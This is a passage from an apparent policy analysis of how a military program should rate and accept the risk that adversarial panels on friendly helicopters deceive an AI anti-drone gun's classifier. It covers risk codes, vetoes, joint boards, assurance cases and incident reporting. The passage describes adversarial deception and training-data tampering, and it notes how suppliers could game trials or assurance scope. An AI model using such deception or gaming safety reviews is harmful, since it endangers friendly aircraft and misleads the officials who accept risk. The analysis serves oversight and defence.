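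The rule also passes on overestimates from both sides. If each side independently overrated one Serious hazard in five as High, the acquisition executive would receive 36% of the Serious hazards, instead of the 20% with only one side rating. Either side can inflate a rating to win money for a fix it favours. A program manager who wants a lower rating has to influence both sides, but could do so by keeping physical markings out of the tester's scope.

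**Recording two codes** preserves the disagreement. The acceptance official can see that the gun is rated 1D when nobody attacks it and 1B "if attacked", which assumes an attempt. The program has to pay for attack trials to support the second code. It also has to state in advance which code determines who accepts the risk. Otherwise, it can take the milder code to the program executive and mention the other in an annex. The second code is easy to manipulate through the choice of attack. If the supplier picks the panels for the trial, it may pick ineffective ones, so the tester should choose them.

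A veto makes it clearest who decides, but it may also have the most serious drawbacks. The person who holds it may be blamed if an approved gun shoots down a helicopter, but will rarely be blamed for a drone that a rejected gun would have stopped. Refusing is therefore safer for the official, even when it isn't safer for the airbase. A veto holder can also withhold approval of one hazard until an unrelated demand is met.

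A narrower veto would cover only the hazard probability. In a November 2025 memorandum, the Department of the Air Force (2025) gave its munitions board exclusive authority over hazard probabilities for individual items. For urgent needs, analysts could still lower the mishap probability of a larger system, such as an aircraft, to reflect that system's protections, but they needed the board chair's written endorsement to lower the item's own probability. The memorandum was to expire within a year, although the Air Force could keep the rule by revising the underlying instruction.

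On the gun, an independent tester could similarly control the value used for *s*, the chance that an attempt deceives the classifier. Suppose everyone accepts a 0.05 chance of an attempt and a 0.1 chance that the later protections fail. With the measured *s* of 0.5, the total is 0.003 and the code is 1C. A supplier might promise that the next retraining will cut *s* to 0.05, which would lower the total to 0.00075 and the code to 1D. Under the narrow veto, the program could not use that figure until the tester had measured it. The program could still claim credit for a radar check, because that changes a different factor.

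Programs can try to avoid any veto by claiming that a change is too minor to need review or that a need is too urgent to wait for one. The Air Force memorandum allowed a shorter review for urgent needs but directed program managers to pursue full certification within 180 days.

**A joint board** makes both sides explain their reasoning to people outside the program. The review process for joint weapons is a useful model because it has a procedure for deadlock. The service coordinator first asks the boards to resolve the conflict, and the program manager may then request a meeting of their chairs. If the chairs can't agree, each states the risk and any limits on use, and the program manager takes the issue to the acceptance authority. As a limit on the gun's use, the tester might propose banning automatic mode wherever friendly helicopters fly. The existing boards are all safety boards, so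 this model would need cybersecurity members.

The main drawback is delay. If the gun stayed in service during a 45-day wait while each vehicle faced 0.01 attempts a month, the attacks would add 0.00075 expected mishaps per vehicle, or 0.15 aircraft across the fleet of 200. The program also pays for the board's labour and travel. Because the program writes the data package, it can bury the panels in an appendix and spend most of its two hours on the gun's brakes. Board members may also settle on a middle rating because both sides can accept it, even though no evidence supports it.

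### One assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, the main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life, while operating within its defined scope. Developers break this claim into smaller ones and collect evidence for each.

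The framework joins safety and security partly through its definitions. It takes "hazard" and "mishap" from MIL-STD-882E but replaces the list of harms with "harm", meaning an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes. It also drops the words "unplanned" and "unintentional". A shot caused by an opponent's panels and a missed drone that damages the mission therefore both count as mishaps. Kapusta and colleagues also treat adversarial threats as an external cause of risk, to be assessed with the other causes.

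The process has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Developers describe the system and its scope, define the claims, and decide what evidence each claim needs and who will review it.
2. **Establish.** They test the system, fix problems and check the fixes, repeating this until the reviewers accept the main claim.
3. **Maintain.** After fielding, they monitor the system, control changes such as retraining, and reassess it when necessary.

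Part of the gun's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier rarely mislabels ordinary friendly aircraft | Tests on independent pictures | Safety engineer |
| Panels rarely make the gun prepare to fire | Complete approaches by marked helicopters | Security tester |
| Nobody has tampered with the training data | Audit of where the pictures and labels came from | Training-data team |
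| A wrong label alone cannot cause a shot | Trials with forced false labels | Safety engineer and security tester |

The layout shows where the two sides disagree. They could accept the same evidence for all four claims and still argue about how often an opponent will try. The official would then know that more classifier tests wouldn't settle that argument.

A case takes a lot of work to write and review, and the program has to update it with every release. Kapusta and colleagues expect some savings because programs could reuse existing safety and cybersecurity evidence instead of repeating tests for different offices. They describe the steps only at a high level and acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the framework. They report no trial on a weapon.

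The main claim applies only within the system's "defined scope", so a supplier could cheat by choosing a convenient scope. It could limit the scope to unmarked aircraft in clear weather and produce a sound argument, although nobody will use the gun that way. Developers also set the criteria reviewers use to express their confidence, so weak criteria could let a weak case pass. The user representative and the tester should therefore agree to the scope and the criteria before testing begins.

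The risk assessment code still determines who signs, even when there is an assurance case. For the gun, the best arrangement is probably one case that contains both codes, with an independent tester controlling *s*. The official code, which includes the estimated attack path, would determine who accepts the risk. Someone would still have to judge how likely an attempt is, but that person would be senior enough to answer for the judgement.

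### Civil aviation keeps cybersecurity separate

Civil aviation has taken the opposite approach. Aircraft makers use two documents from the standards body SAE International, ARP4754 for developing aircraft systems and ARP4761 for assessing their safety. Shortly before the latest revisions came out, Mike Noorman, chair of the responsible committee, told Aerospace America that they intentionally did not address cybersecurity in any way. The committee prefers to wait for industry consensus before writing about an emerging subject. At the time, it was considering a working group on cyber resilience and safety.

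Keeping safety and security guidance in separate documents has practical advantages. The safety assessment document is already 331 pages long, which makes agreement slow. Security advice goes out of date faster, so it is easier to revise in a separate document. Aircraft makers have security standards, such as DO-326A, to address attacks.

The arrangement suits the gun less well. An airliner is nearly always among people who want it to land safely, but the gun is meant to be used against an opponent. A safety assessment that left out deliberate deception would therefore omit part of the gun's normal working conditions. A weapon program could still keep separate safety and security documents, but someone would have to copy each attack that can cause a wrong shot from the security file into the hazard log.

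### Accepting the risk again after fielding

Suppose the army fields the gun at 1D, assuming that one vehicle in 1,000 will face an attempt, and a program executive accepts the Serious risk. A year later, a working panel design appears on the internet. Intelligence staff raise the chance of an attempt to 0.05, the total rises from 0.00055 to 0.003, and the code becomes 1C. Although the gun is unchanged, the program executive's acceptance no longer covers its risk. The acquisition executive now has to accept it, with the concurrence of a user representative of equal standing.

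The Department of Defense lists mishap reports, user feedback, experience with similar systems and "other sources" as reasons to revise a risk. A security test fits under "other sources", so a program can revise a risk after a test without waiting for a mishap, such as a helicopter being shot down.

Two passages in the standard differ on when a program must have a risk accepted again. One requires new acceptance whenever new information shows that the risk is higher or lower than previously recognised. The other requires it when a known hazard has a higher risk *level*. Suppose the gun is already at 1C and better panels raise the expected number of mishaps from 0.003 to 0.045. The code changes to 1B, but the level stays High. A program that followed only the second passage could leave the old acceptance in place despite a fifteenfold increase in expected mishaps.

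Neither passage sets a deadline for the new signature. Because officials must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, the cautious course is to suspend automatic mode until the right official decides. The program could also set in advance the attack success rate above which a trial result would go straight to the acquisition executive. With a 0.05 chance of an attempt and a 0.1 chance that later protections fail, that rate would be one approach in ten, where the code changes from 1D to 1C.

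Retraining can require a new acceptance as well. According to a policy briefing published by NDIA, a defense industry association, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. A retrained classifier is arguably a new configuration, and moving the gun to a base with more helicopter traffic changes its environment. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

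### The proposed incident reporting program

An AI incident reporting program could alert weapon programs to new attacks sooner. A House Armed Services subcommittee proposed one in May 2026 as part of the draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, it would be the first federal program of its kind. On 2 June 2026 it was still draft language, and the full committee was due to consider the bill on 4 June.

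Under the draft, the defense secretary would name an official to manage the reporting, tracking, analysis and correction of incidents. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected disclosures. These could include the labelling company's staff, who may be the only people able to notice a colleague altering the gun's training images.

Shared reports could help estimate the chance of an attempt, which no trial can measure. Even if the fleet of 200 records no attempts, the upper limit on that chance is about 0.015 per vehicle, at 95% confidence. Pooling records from similar guns would lower the limit. About 300 vehicle lifetimes without an attempt would bring it down to 0.01, the value at which the gun's code changes.

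The calculation works only if people recognise attempts and report them. When the panels fail to cause a wrong label, the gun's crew sees an oddly painted helicopter with a correct label and has little reason to report it. Reports of wrong shots that operators vetoed would be easier to collect, and would show how often the veto works outside a trial. The draft's definition of an incident should cover these vetoed shots.

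Contractors may withhold information. The draft promises only that a report made in good faith will not, by itself, lead to adverse contract action, and the alert suggests that some companies might become less willing to share unfinished models with the government. A rise in reports could also mean that more people have learned to file them, so programs would need to know how many guns were in use, and for how long, before treating the rise as a change in the threat.
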